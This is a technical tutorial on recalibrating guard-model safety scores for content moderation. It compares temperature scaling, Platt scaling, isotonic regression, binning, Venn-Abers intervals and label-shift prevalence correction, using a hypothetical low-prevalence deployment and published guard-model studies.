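The intercept alone achieves most of the possible improvement. Adding a slope lowers the upper band from 0.84 to 0.73, close to the true 0.70. Beta calibration is exact here only because it has three parameters for three bands, and eight violations are too few to estimate a third parameter reliably.

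Temperature scaling makes the upper band slightly worse. The 95,000 low-scoring messages dominate the fit, and their scores need to fall from 0.01 to 0.005. With no intercept, temperature scaling can lower them only by pushing all scores away from one half, which raises the high scores that were already too high.

### Why temperature cannot follow a changed definition

Temperature scaling doesn't change which messages a system flags with a threshold of 0.5. A score of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, and dividing log-odds by a positive temperature doesn't change their sign, so no score crosses the threshold.

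In the earlier severity example, the operator's correct log-odds are 2 lower than the developer's. A message with a score of 0.8 has log-odds of 1.39, so its correct log-odds are −0.61, a probability of 0.35. Temperature scaling can't produce that probability, because increasing T moves the score from 0.8 toward 0.5 but never below it. The operator could move the cutoff by hand to flag the right messages, but the probabilities would still be wrong.

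*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general-purpose language models as moderators on about 1,400 items from seven benchmarks, half of them harmful. Llama-3.1-8B was an extreme case, flagging 85% of the benign items. Hu fitted one temperature for each model on half of the items and measured ECE on the other half. Llama's temperature was about 9, which turns a score of 0.99 into 0.62. Its ECE fell from 0.37 to 0.12, but it still flagged 85% of benign items. The other five models had less lopsided errors or less extreme scores, and their ECE after temperature scaling was 0.035 to 0.051.

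### Shrinking toward the original score

With few labels, the fitted parameters can be further from the truth than a = 1 and b = 0, the values that leave the score unchanged. An operator can guard against this by adding a penalty to the loss:

L(a, b) + (a − 1)²/(2τ_a²) + b²/(2τ_b²)

The penalty is equivalent to a prior belief that a is within about τ_a of 1 and b within about τ_b of 0. As labels accumulate, L grows while the penalty stays the same, so the data gradually outweigh the prior.

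In the invented deployment, the slope has a standard error of roughly 0.32 with 100 random labels and 0.16 with 400. Suppose an unlucky sample gives a slope of 0.4. With τ_a = 0.25 and no penalty on b, the penalized estimate is about 0.77 for 100 labels and 0.57 for 400. The true slope is 0.83, so shrinkage moves the estimate closer to it in both cases. Shrinkage would make the estimate worse if the guard model were so overconfident that the true slope was 0.4.

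Standard software often has a built-in penalty that shrinks the slope toward 0 instead of 1. A slope of 0 gives every message the same probability, which destroys the ranking. To shrink the slope toward 1, the operator can enter x as a fixed offset and fit σ(x + δx + b), with the penalty on δ. Smoothed targets also shrink the slope toward 0. If all 400 labels are safe, every target is 1/402, and the best fit gives every message a probability of 0.0025. A penalty toward a = 1 keeps the ranking in that case. It also keeps the slope finite, so the operator can use the plain labels instead of smoothed targets.

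Zero is a less natural center for the penalty on b. If half of the developer's training data was unsafe, correcting for a deployment prevalence of 2% would by itself require b = −3.9, and a strong penalty toward 0 would keep the scores too high. It is safer to penalize b lightly, or to center the penalty on the shift the operator expects from the change in prevalence. With only eight violations, b will be uncertain whichever center the operator chooses.

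### The baseline study of guard models

Liu and colleagues tested three corrections on nine guard models, using 12 public benchmarks. Six of the models judge both prompts and responses, and three judge only responses. The table gives ECE in percent, averaged over seven prompt benchmarks and four response benchmarks. (The twelfth benchmark, of jailbreak attacks, is separate.)

| Model | Prompts: raw | Temp. | Context. | Batch | Responses: raw | Temp. | Context. | Batch |
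|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5 | 26.3 | 25.8 | 29.1 | 22.7 | 19.4 | 19.1 | 20.5 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9 | 22.2 | 20.0 | 24.1 | 23.2 | 20.5 | 30.2 | 23.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1 | 16.1 | 15.4 | 21.3 | 24.0 | 22.0 | 30.6 | 23.7 |
| Aegis Defensive | 22.7 | 22.8 | 21.7 | 29.5 | 26.1 | 24.2 | 19.0 | 23.3 |
| Aegis Permissive | 22.0 | 21.7 | 21.8 | 28.7 | 19.4 | 18.9 | 20.0 | 22.1 |
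| WildGuard | 14.4 | 14.0 | 24.1 | 21.3 | 18.8 | 18.3 | 20.8 | 18.6 |
| HarmBench-Llama | – | – | – | – | 28.0 | 26.2 | 38.4 | 27.6 |
| HarmBench-Mistral | – | – | – | – | 17.8 | 14.6 | 26.5 | 19.0 |
| MD-Judge | – | – | – | – | 11.4 | 14.5 | 33.3 | 14.6 |

The raw averages combine very different results from individual benchmarks. WildGuard's ECE ranged from 4.4% on one set of prompts to 33.8% on another. ECE also varied with the model that wrote the text. On responses to jailbreak attempts, Llama Guard's ECE was 10.5% for responses from Llama 2 and 49.4% for those from Solar, although these groups contained only 69 and 45 responses. An old correction may therefore no longer fit after an operator changes the chatbot that a guard model monitors.

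Most of the models were overconfident. On one prompt benchmark, most predictions by Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had a confidence between 90% and 100%. A temperature above 1 can reduce overconfidence, but Liu and colleagues did not have a validation set for each benchmark. They instead fitted each model's temperature on XSTest, which contains 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones and 200 unsafe prompts, and used that temperature on every benchmark.

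For responses, this lowered average ECE for eight of the nine models, by 0.5 to 3.3 points. MD-Judge's ECE rose on all four benchmarks, probably because the model was not overconfident to begin with. For prompts, the averages hardly changed, and even they overstate the benefit because they include XSTest itself. Llama Guard's ECE fell from 20.5% to 9.4% on XSTest, but its average on the other prompt benchmarks fell only from 29.8% to 29.1%.

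Temperature scaling worked better when the labels came from the same source as the benchmark. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues fitted temperatures for the three Llama Guard versions on 100 examples from the training data of WildGuardMix, one of the benchmarks.

| ECE on WildGuardMix (%) | Raw | Temperature from XSTest | Temperature from 100 in-domain examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, prompts | 28.6 | 26.0 | 19.9 |
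| Llama Guard 2, prompts | 26.8 | 26.0 | 19.9 |
| Llama Guard 3, prompts | 20.5 | 20.4 | 16.4 |
| Llama Guard, responses | 14.2 | 14.0 | 11.6 |
| Llama Guard 2, responses | 12.8 | 13.6 | 9.8 |
| Llama Guard 3, responses | 11.1 | 13.0 | 8.6 |

This is the study's most encouraging result for an operator who can label only a few examples, because 100 local examples beat 450 from elsewhere in every row of the table. But 44% of the WildGuardMix test prompts are unsafe, so 100 examples with a similar mix would include far more unsafe ones than 400 random messages from the hypothetical deployment.

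The remaining errors suggest these models needed an intercept. On the WildGuardMix prompts, the three versions missed 35% to 61% of unsafe prompts but flagged only 2% to 4% of safe ones. Their scores were too low overall, and temperature scaling cannot raise a score from below 0.5 to above it. Liu and colleagues did not test Platt scaling, which could have corrected this.

### Corrections that need no labels

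Contextual calibration estimates a guard model's bias by giving it an input without content. Liu and colleagues used a single space. The method divides the probability of each label by the probability that the model gives that label for the space. If the results are then rescaled to add up to 1,

new log-odds = logit(s) − logit(s_space)

This method calibrates only the intercept, b, and uses the space instead of local labels to set it. It assumes that a message without content should score 0.5.

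The assumption is questionable for a guard model, since a blank message is safe. WildGuard gave a single space a 99.5% probability of being safe, and the method treats this correct answer as a bias. To correct for it, the method adds 5.3 to every message's log-odds of being unsafe, enough to raise a probability of 0.01 to 0.67. WildGuard's ECE rose from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI's moderation benchmark and from 19.8% to 39.0% on ToxicChat. On two benchmarks with only unsafe prompts, its ECE fell to 0.2% or less, as it would for any model that confidently flags everything.

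Contextual calibration lowered the average prompt ECE of the other five models, and Liu and colleagues recommend it for prompts when no validation set is available. The recommendation may not carry over to live traffic. For four of those five models, the space also scored as more likely safe than unsafe, so the correction raised every score. This helps on benchmarks where unsafe prompts are common and the model misses many of them, but scores in the invented deployment need to go down. ToxicChat is closer to that situation than the other prompt benchmarks, with 13% of its prompts unsafe. The method raised ECE there for Llama Guard 2 (from 15.9% to 22.8%) and Llama Guard 3 (from 14.5% to 21.7%), though it helped the original Llama Guard. For responses, it worsened the calibration of seven of the nine models.

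Batch calibration uses the average score over a batch of unlabeled messages as its baseline, instead of the score for a space. A message with an average score then gets a probability of 0.5, which makes sense only if about half the batch is unsafe. The method raised average prompt ECE for all six models. On SimpleSafetyTests, where every prompt is unsafe, Llama Guard 3's ECE rose from 7.6% to 24.9%.

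When violations are rare, batch calibration makes the opposite error and overestimates risk. The average score in the invented deployment is 0.039, so batch calibration would add 3.2 to every message's log-odds. Scores in the lowest band would rise from 0.01 to 0.20, although the true risk there is 0.005. Fitting an intercept is better for any operator with at least a few dozen local labels.

### Results from newer guard models

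Newer guard models still need correction. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) measured the calibration of 12 existing guard models on seven benchmarks, and only Llama Guard 3 had an average ECE below 10%. Llama Guard 4 averaged 12.7% and the largest Qwen3Guard 13.8%. Llama Guard 4's log loss was 1.69, far worse than the 0.69 that a constant score of 0.5 would get, so it must have made some mistakes with extreme confidence. Temperature scaling is well suited to these errors, but Lek and colleagues did not try it.

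On OpenAI's moderation benchmark, Lek and colleagues report an ECE of 28.8% for the smallest Qwen3Guard, while *UniGuard* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) reports 4.5%. The gap is probably due to how each study treated the "controversial" verdict. Lek and colleagues used strict mode, and the higher F1 that Pham and colleagues report on this benchmark suggests that they counted controversial messages as safe. If so, that choice affects ECE more than any temperature in the studies described here.

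Pham and colleagues also tested temperature scaling on a guard model that had to judge new kinds of input, including logs of AI agents' actions and cases with a policy written into the prompt. They fitted the temperature on synthetic validation data in other formats, and as with XSTest, the mismatched temperature removed only part of the error. Average ECE over three benchmarks was 30.0% without calibration, 18.5% with temperature scaling and 15.3% with contextual calibration. Thermometer, which trains an auxiliary model to predict a suitable temperature, reached 10.3%. Their own method, which penalizes overconfidence during training, reached 7.9% but requires retraining the guard model.

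### Saturated scores

All of these corrections assume that scores vary. Some guard models write out their reasoning before they give a verdict, and that reasoning usually determines the verdict word. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, found that 99.8% of the scores from one such model, the 3-billion-parameter GuardReasoner-VL, were at 0 or 1. When Na limited the false-positive rate to 1%, the model kept only about a tenth of its recall, because no cutoff could separate its confident correct flags from its confident wrong ones.

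If a score has only two values, Platt scaling can still give the right probability for each. Suppose the guard model in the invented deployment gave 1 to every message in the upper two bands and 0 to the rest. The operator would learn that 30% of the messages scored 1 and 0.5% of those scored 0 are violations. The operator could use these rates to decide whether to act on the model's flags, but could no longer flag the upper band alone. *ConformalGuard* (2026) makes a similar point about general-purpose language models used as classifiers without further training, whose scores took only a few distinct values.

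Some saturation comes from rounding. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, the largest value below 1 is 0.996, so scores of 0.999 and 0.99999 both round to 1. Their log-odds are 6.9 and 11.5, a difference that temperature or Platt scaling could use. Operators who run the model themselves should therefore save the two logits in a more precise format, not just the score. If a service returns only exact zeros and ones, the log-odds are infinite. Clipping the scores to 0.001 and 0.999 makes the fit possible but doesn't restore the lost information.

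Rounding cannot fully explain scores of 0 or 1 when a model writes out its reasoning first, because the reasoning has already settled the verdict. An operator could run the model several times on each message and use the share of unsafe verdicts as a score. But when Na sampled GuardReasoner-VL's reasoning repeatedly, two runs on the same text disagreed only 2.5% of the time, so most messages would still score 0 or 1. Each run also took about ten seconds.

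Na's own guard model gives its verdict in a single pass, without written reasoning, and its scores spread over the whole range. Its ECE was 4.3%, and fitting a single temperature reduced it to 1.5%. It matched or slightly exceeded the reasoning model's accuracy on responses but was less accurate on prompts. Before choosing a guard model, an operator who plans to recalibrate should look at a histogram of each candidate's scores on local traffic, which requires no labels.

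## Isotonic regression and binning compared with Platt scaling

Platt scaling assumes that the correct log-odds are a straight-line function of the guard model's log-odds. If the true relation bends, extra labels cannot remove the resulting error. Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability. With the labeled messages sorted by score, from s₁ to sₙ, and y = 1 for an unsafe label, it finds the function g that minimizes

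Σ(yᵢ − g(sᵢ))², subject to g(s₁) ≤ g(s₂) ≤ … ≤ g(sₙ)

The solution is a step function, and the same steps also minimize log loss.

### Fitting the steps by hand

The standard algorithm, pool-adjacent-violators, starts by giving every message its own label as its value. Whenever a message or group has a higher value than the next one up the scale, the algorithm merges the two and gives the merged group the average of all its labels. It stops when the values never fall from left to right. (The "violators" in the name are neighbors in the wrong order, not messages that break a policy.) Here are ten messages, four of them unsafe:

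| Score | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Merge 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Merge 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Merge 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Merge 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
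| Merge 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 |

The unsafe message at 0.15 comes just before three safe ones, so the algorithm pools all four and gives them a probability of 0.25. Merge 4 pools the messages at 0.68 and 0.81. Their average of 0.50 is lower than the value of 1 at 0.55, so the algorithm pools all three. The final function has four steps, with probabilities of 0, 0.25, 0.67 and 1, and a new message with a score of 0.35 gets a probability of 0.25.

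Each step of the isotonic fit equals the share of unsafe labels among the messages on it, so the fit is perfectly calibrated on the messages used to produce it, even if it does badly on new ones. *UCCI* (2026), which describes a system for routing queries between a small and a large language model, reports an ECE of 0.03 for isotonic regression and 0.08 for temperature scaling on the calibration set. This kind of comparison automatically favors isotonic regression, so an operator has to compare the methods on labels that weren't used to fit either one.

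### Zeros, ones and ties

In the example, isotonic regression gives a probability of exactly 0 to every message that scores below 0.08, based on two safe labels, and exactly 1 to every message that scores above 0.96, based on one unsafe label. It always gives 0 to messages that score below the lowest-scoring message labeled unsafe, and it gives 1 to the highest-scoring messages unless the labeled message with the highest score is safe.

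These extremes do the most harm when violations are rare. In the invented deployment, about one in seven random samples of 400 has no violation with a score below 0.1. Isotonic regression then gives that whole band a probability of 0, although it contains 475 violations a day. The operator would not flag a message with a probability of 0 at any cost ratio, and a single violation among such messages makes the log loss infinite. In about 70% of samples, the highest-scoring message is unsafe. Isotonic regression then gives a probability of 1 to the roughly 250 or more messages a day that score above it, though about 30% of them are safe. Clipping the output, for example to between 0.0025 and 0.9975, keeps the log loss finite but still leaves the top estimates far too high.

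The flat steps also create ties. Every step above 0 must contain at least one unsafe label, so eight unsafe labels allow at most nine different probabilities for all 100,000 messages. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) measured this effect in 11 models that state their own confidence, on two tasks. Isotonic regression reduced the number of distinct confidence levels from an average of 20.2 to 5.3, and to one in the worst cases. Platt scaling kept every level, and the study used it to decide which answers to pass on to a stronger system.

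Ties matter when reviewers can read only some of the messages in a step. If 4,000 messages share a probability of 0.2 and reviewers have time for 1,000, they can't use the probability to choose which ones to read. If the system keeps the guard model's raw score, reviewers can use it to order messages that have the same recalibrated probability.

### Bins with equal counts

Histogram binning fixes the number of steps in advance. It sorts the n labeled messages by score, cuts them into B bins with equal counts, and gives each bin the share of its labels that are unsafe. Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting*, prove that with probability at least 1 − α, every bin's estimate is within ε of the true share, where

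ε = √(log(2B/α) / (2(⌊n/B⌋ − 1)))

and ⌊n/B⌋ is n/B rounded down. The guarantee requires independent labels drawn from the same traffic as future messages, but it assumes nothing about the shape of the relation between score and risk. Platt scaling can have no such guarantee, because a continuous curve can be wrong between any two points that the labels cover.

The proof has to account for using the same messages to set the bin edges and estimate the shares. Gupta and Ramdas show that once the edges are known, the other messages in a bin behave like independent draws from that range of scores, so it is enough to leave out the few messages that lie exactly on an edge. An older proof avoided the problem by using half the data to set the edges and the other half to estimate the shares. It required about 17,500 labels to get within 0.1 for 90% of cases with ten bins. The new proof requires 1,500,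 or 2,900 if all ten bins must be within 0.1 at once. On a dataset of credit-card defaults, 500 labels were enough in practice for the easier target.

Gupta and Ramdas suggest five bins for 1,000 labels, which keeps the error within 0.12, and ten bins for 5,000, which keeps it within 0.08. With 400 labels, five bins and α = 0.1, their formula gives an error bound of 0.17, which is too loose to be useful in a bin where the true share of unsafe examples is 0.5%. The bound covers the worst case, a share near one half, so an exact binomial interval is much tighter when violations are rare. If none of the 80 labels in a bin is unsafe, the 95% upper limit on the bin's true share is 3.7%.

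Equal-count bins cause a different problem in the invented deployment. With five bins, the top one covers the highest-scoring 20% of traffic. It includes the middle and upper bands, but three quarters of its messages come from the lowest band, where almost everything is safe, so the bin's true share of violations is about 8%. An operator who considers a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm flags messages with an estimated violation probability above 10%. This operator would flag nothing and miss all 1,975 violations.

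Setting the cutoffs at scores of 0.1 and 0.9 instead would separate the bands but leave only about four labels in the upper one. In Gupta and Ramdas's tests, isotonic regression and equal-width bins had small errors for a typical message, but they failed when every bin had to be accurate. Both methods put most of the data in a few bins and leave little in the others.

### Platt scaling followed by binning

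Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, combine the two approaches in a method called scaling-binning. It has three steps:

1. Fit a simple curve, such as Platt's, to the labels.
2. Choose bins that hold equal numbers of the curve's outputs.
3. Give each bin the average of the curve's outputs in it, not the average of its labels.

The outputs within a bin vary much less than labels of 0 and 1, so their average is more precise. With B bins, the number of labels the hybrid needs to reach a calibration error of ε grows as 1/ε² + B, compared with B/ε² for histogram binning, ignoring logarithmic factors. When Kumar and colleagues recalibrated an image classifier with 1,000 examples and 100 bins per class, the hybrid's calibration error was 35% lower than histogram binning's.

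Only the first step, fitting the curve, needs labels. Kumar and colleagues divide one labeled dataset among the three steps, but an operator can run the second and third on unlabeled traffic and use all 400 labels for the first. With a day's traffic and 100 bins, the top bin would hold 1,000 messages, which are exactly the messages in the upper band of the invented deployment.

Bins are worth adding to a working Platt curve because they make its calibration error measurable. When an evaluator averages a continuous output over wide bins, errors in opposite directions cancel. On the ImageNet image benchmark, a Platt-scaled classifier's calibration error appeared to be about 0.02 when measured with 15 bins, but finer bins showed that it was at least twice as large. Binned outputs take a limited number of values, so an evaluator with enough labels can check each one.

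Scaling-binning keeps any error in the shape of the fitted curve. On Gupta and Ramdas's credit data, it was nearly the best method with 1,000 labels, but histogram binning beat it with 7,000.

### Venn-Abers intervals

Isotonic regression outputs a single probability for each step, whether the step is based on one label or a thousand. *Venn-Abers Predictors* (2012) introduced a variant that reflects this difference in evidence by returning an interval between two probabilities, p₀ and p₁. To judge a new message, the operator adds it to the labeled sample as if it were safe, runs isotonic regression, and takes the message's fitted value as p₀. The operator then repeats the fit with the message marked unsafe to get p₁.

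Suppose a message with a score of 0.99 arrives after the ten in the earlier table. If it counts as safe, the algorithm pools it with the four messages before it, three of which are unsafe, so p₀ = 3/5 = 0.6. If it counts as unsafe, it stays at the top with p₁ = 1. Ordinary isotonic regression would give it a probability of 1, while the interval from 0.6 to 1 shows how little evidence there is. If a single number is needed, the formula p₁/(1 − p₀ + p₁), which never returns exactly 0 or 1, gives 0.71.

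When a message joins a step with k labels and the step does not split, the interval is 1/(k + 1) wide. Suppose a sample from the deployment has 380 labels in the lowest band, two of them unsafe, and four in the upper band, three of them unsafe. If isotonic regression pools each band into one step, the intervals are 0.5% to 0.8% for the lowest band and 60% to 80% for the upper one. *Self-Calibrating Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes the same general behavior, in which the set of predictions widens when isotonic regression overfits a small sample and shrinks toward a single value as labels accumulate.

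*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the interval is guaranteed to contain a calibrated prediction if the labeled messages and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution. That prediction is p₁ if the message is unsafe and p₀ if it is safe. Among all messages for which it equals 0.3, 30% are unsafe. The operator doesn't know which end of the interval is the calibrated prediction, and the interval may not contain the probability that this particular message is unsafe.

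### Bias and variance

Platt scaling has little variance because it estimates only two numbers, but it is biased if the true curve has a different shape from the one it fits. The fitted curve approaches the best curve of that shape at a rate of 1/√n, where n is the number of labeled examples, so halving the random error takes four times as many labels. Isotonic regression can approach any non-decreasing curve, but more slowly. *Generalized Venn and Venn-Abers Calibration with Applications in Conformal Prediction* (2025) cites a result that its squared calibration error shrinks as n^(−2/3). The error itself therefore shrinks as n^(−1/3), and halving it takes eight times as many labels. Sun, Song and Hero show in *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* that binning has the same rate if the number of bins grows suitably with n.

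An operator can't tell from these rates which method does better at 400 labels, but the errors can be calculated for the invented deployment. The table compares Platt scaling with averaging the labels in each of the three bands. Averaging within known bands is easier than isotonic regression, which also has to estimate where the steps fall. As before, each message has its band's average score, and errors are in percentage points.

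| Band | True share | Labels expected in 400 | Standard error, band average | Standard error, Platt | Platt's error with unlimited labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 0.5% | 380 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.0 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 20% | 16 | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| Above 0.9 | 70% | 4 | 23 | 16 | 3 |

In the upper band, Platt scaling has a permanent error of 3 points but 7 points less random error than band averages, because labels from the other bands help fit its curve. Band averages become more accurate in this band only after about 14,000 randomly sampled labels, which would include about 280 violations. That number depends heavily on how well Platt's curve fits. If its permanent error were 10 points instead of 3, about 1,100 labels would be enough.

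### Experiments with small and large samples

In the best-known comparison, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana's *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning* (2005), isotonic regression outperformed Platt scaling only with roughly 1,000 or more calibration examples. The classifiers tested predate language models, and a threshold in total examples does not transfer well to rare events. A set of 1,000 labels includes 250 positives if a quarter of the examples are positive, but only about 20 in the invented deployment.

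More recent results on tabular data also favor Platt scaling or a smoothed form of isotonic regression when confident mistakes are especially harmful. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* compared calibration methods on 21 classifiers. Venn-Abers, the smoothed form, lowered log loss by an average of 14.2%, beta calibration by 13.7% and Platt scaling by 9.8%, while isotonic regression raised it slightly. Isotonic regression improved the average Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between probability and label, by 3.7%. Predicted probabilities of exactly 0 or 1 would explain this pattern, since the log loss for a confident mistake has no upper limit, while its Brier score is at most 1. The study's version of Platt scaling uses the raw score instead of its log-odds, which may have made it less effective.

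*Beyond ECE* (2026) tested XGBoost, a tree-based classifier, on 15 datasets and looked for high confidence in wrong predictions. By its measure, the uncalibrated outputs were risky on six datasets, the Platt-scaled outputs on three, and the isotonic regression outputs on 11. Isotonic regression did better in *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026), a study of models that predict which telephone customers will leave. It was the best calibration method for four of the five classifiers, and Platt scaling was a strong second for the worst-calibrated classifiers. But roughly a quarter of the customers in that dataset leave, so positive examples are plentiful. The study also judged the methods partly by ECE, which does not penalize an isolated extreme mistake much.

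Direct tests with a few hundred examples are less common. *Cross-Cultural Expert-Level Art Critique Evaluation with Vision-Language Models* (2026) calibrated automatic grades for art criticism on 50 to 295 examples. The average errors of isotonic regression and a two-parameter S-shaped curve never differed by more than 0.005, and neither method won at every size. Isotonic regression's results varied more between repeats, with a standard deviation of 0.023 against 0.014 at 50 examples and 0.010 against 0.004 at 200. An operator fits a correction only once, so this variation matters even when the average errors are equal. The test probably favored isotonic regression, because grades carry more information than a set of safe and unsafe labels with only eight unsafe examples.

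A smooth curve with a penalty on sharp bends is a possible compromise. *Streaming Model Cascades for Semantic SQL* (2026) uses one to decide which database rows a cheap model can handle, arguing that Platt scaling is too rigid and isotonic regression overfits when labels are scarce. The penalty lets the curve bend more as labels accumulate.

### A test on 18 guard models

*Calibrated Deferral Routing for Cost-Efficient Guardrails* (ICML 2026) reports the broadest recalibration test on guard models, covering 18 models from the Granite Guardian, Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and GuardReasoner families on ten benchmarks. Before recalibration, the models' ECE ranged from 6% to 28%. Isotonic regression, Platt scaling or temperature scaling brought it below 2.5% in most cases. Liu and colleagues got much worse results when they fitted temperatures on one dataset and applied them to others.

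The study used the recalibrated scores for deferral, in which a small guard model classifies every message and passes only the uncertain ones to a larger model. With a 2-billion-parameter model in front of an 8-billion-parameter one, accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the large model's, and the cost of running the system fell by 55%. If cost is proportional to model size, the small model costs a quarter as much as the large one, so a 55% saving means that about one message in five went to the large model.

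Calibration matters for deferral because the rule compares the small model's chance of error with the cost of a second opinion. An overconfident model would keep cases it should defer. Isotonic regression's ties are a drawback here too, because all messages on a step get the same probability, and the system must defer all of them or none unless it uses the raw score to break the tie.

An ECE below 2.5% would be less informative on live traffic, where low-scoring messages dominate the average, so an operator should separately check calibration for messages near the decision threshold.

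### Choosing a method by the number of unsafe labels

The number of examples in the rarer class limits how detailed a recalibration function can be, so the choice of method should depend on the number of unsafe labels as well as the total. The table gives rough cutoffs for random samples.

| Unsafe labels | Total labels at 2% prevalence | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 | Fewer than 500 | Intercept only, or Platt scaling with a penalty that keeps the slope near 1 |
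| 10 to 200 | 500 to 10,000 | Platt scaling on the log-odds |
| More than 200 | More than 10,000 | Isotonic regression or Venn-Abers, if it beats Platt scaling on separate labels |

The last row also requires at least 1,000 labels in total because, if half the sample is unsafe, 400 labels include 200 unsafe ones but are still too few. The cutoff of 200 is a judgment based on the deployment's crossover at about 280 violations and on Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana's threshold, which corresponds to 250 positives if a quarter of the examples are positive. An operator who sees a clear bend that Platt's curve misses can switch earlier, preferably to beta calibration or a penalized smooth curve, which need fewer labels than isotonic regression.

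The operator in the hypothetical deployment has labels for 400 randomly sampled examples, about eight of which are violations, so the first row of the table applies. The operator would need 25 times as many labels for the last row to apply.

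## Correcting for a different share of unsafe content

Intercept-only calibration, the simplest choice for an operator with fewer than ten unsafe labels, adds one number to every message's log-odds. Under label shift, that number depends only on the share of unsafe messages in the developer's data and in the operator's traffic. An operator who knows both shares can calculate the number without fitting anything. Several statistical methods can estimate the share in the operator's traffic from unlabeled messages, which are free, but they work only if the operator and the developer agree on what counts as unsafe.

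### Multiplying the odds

Bayes' rule splits the odds that a message is unsafe into two factors:

P(y = 1 | x) / P(y = 0 | x) = [P(x | y = 1) / P(x | y = 0)] × [P(y = 1) / P(y = 0)]

The first factor, the likelihood ratio, is how much more common the message is among unsafe messages than among safe ones. The second is the prior odds, the odds for a message nobody has read yet. The same equation holds for the operator's distribution Q. Under label shift the likelihood ratio is the same in both, so dividing one equation by the other removes it:

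operator's odds = developer's odds × (operator's prior odds / developer's prior odds)

Suppose a guard model gives a message a score of 0.70, calibrated on developer data in which 20% of messages are unsafe. Only 2% of the operator's messages are unsafe, so the prior odds fall from 0.20/0.80 = 0.25 to 0.02/0.98 = 0.0204, a ratio of 0.082. Multiplying the score's odds, 0.70/0.30 = 2.33, by this ratio gives corrected odds of 0.19, or a probability of 0.16. On the log-odds scale, the correction subtracts 2.5 from every message's score. The same correction lowers a score of 0.95 to 0.61.

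*Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) gives the formula for any number of classes. In its example, a medical study recruits equal numbers of sick and healthy people, so a classifier trained on the study's data overstates the risk for the general population.

### Estimating prevalence without local labels

An operator who doesn't know the local prevalence, π, can try to infer it from how often the guard model flags traffic. Let t be the share of unsafe messages that the model flags and f its false-positive rate. Then

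flagged share = tπ + f(1 − π), so π = (flagged share − f) / (t − f)

The developer measures t and f on labeled test data, so the operator only has to count flags. If the developer reports a detection rate (t) of 95% and a false-positive rate (f) of 3%, and the model flags 5% of local traffic, the estimated share of unsafe content is (0.05 − 0.03)/(0.95 − 0.03) = 2.2%.

Epidemiologists worked out this calculation for imperfect screening tests in the 1960s. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) extended its theory to modern classifiers under the name black-box shift estimation. With more than two classes, the method inverts the confusion matrix, a table of how often the classifier gives each output for each true class. The scores don't need to be calibrated, because the method uses only the classifier's error rates. It requires that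 t and f differ, and that every class in the operator's traffic also appears in the developer's data. The paper proves an error bound that gets looser as the classifier gets worse at telling the classes apart.

When violations are rare, most of the uncertainty comes from the false-positive rate, f. If the true rate in the example is 2% instead of 3%, the estimate should be 3.2%, and if it is 4%, the estimate should be 1.1%. At 6%, the formula gives a negative prevalence, which software usually replaces with zero. A ten-point error in the detection rate, t, matters much less, since t = 85% gives an estimate of 2.4%.

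*Quantification Under Prior Probability Shift* (Vaz, Izbicki and Stern, 2018) derives the estimate's standard error. In this example, it is 0.8 percentage points if the developer's test set has 1,000 examples, half of them unsafe. Labeling 400 random local messages and counting the violations gives an estimate with a standard error of 0.7 points and does not require label shift. If label shift does hold, the operator can reduce the standard error to about 0.5 points by averaging the two estimates, weighting each by the inverse of its squared standard error. In the paper's tests on five datasets with 10 to 50 local labels, this average was about as good as the better of the two estimates when their errors differed greatly, and about 30% more accurate when their errors were similar.

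Saerens and colleagues proposed another method, which uses the scores themselves instead of counting flags. It is an instance of expectation-maximization (EM), a general technique for fitting models when some of the data, here the labels, are missing:

1. Start with the developer's prevalence as the guess for π.
2. Correct every local message's score from the developer's prevalence to the current guess, using the odds formula.
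3. Take the average corrected score as the new guess, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until it stops changing.

Suppose that the developer's data were 20% unsafe and that label shift holds exactly in the invented deployment. Calibrated scores for the three bands would then be 0.059, 0.756 and 0.967. Their average over a day's traffic is 9.6%, well below the starting guess of 20%, so the next round corrects the scores downward. The guess falls from 20% to 9.6%, 5.6%, 4.0%, 3.2% and 2.7%, and eventually settles at the true share of 1.975%. The corrected scores then equal the bands' true unsafe shares of 0.5%, 20% and 70%.

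The final guess is the prevalence that makes the observed scores most likely. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2019) proves that the log-likelihood is concave, so the procedure can't stop at a merely local maximum, a possibility Saerens and colleagues had warned about.

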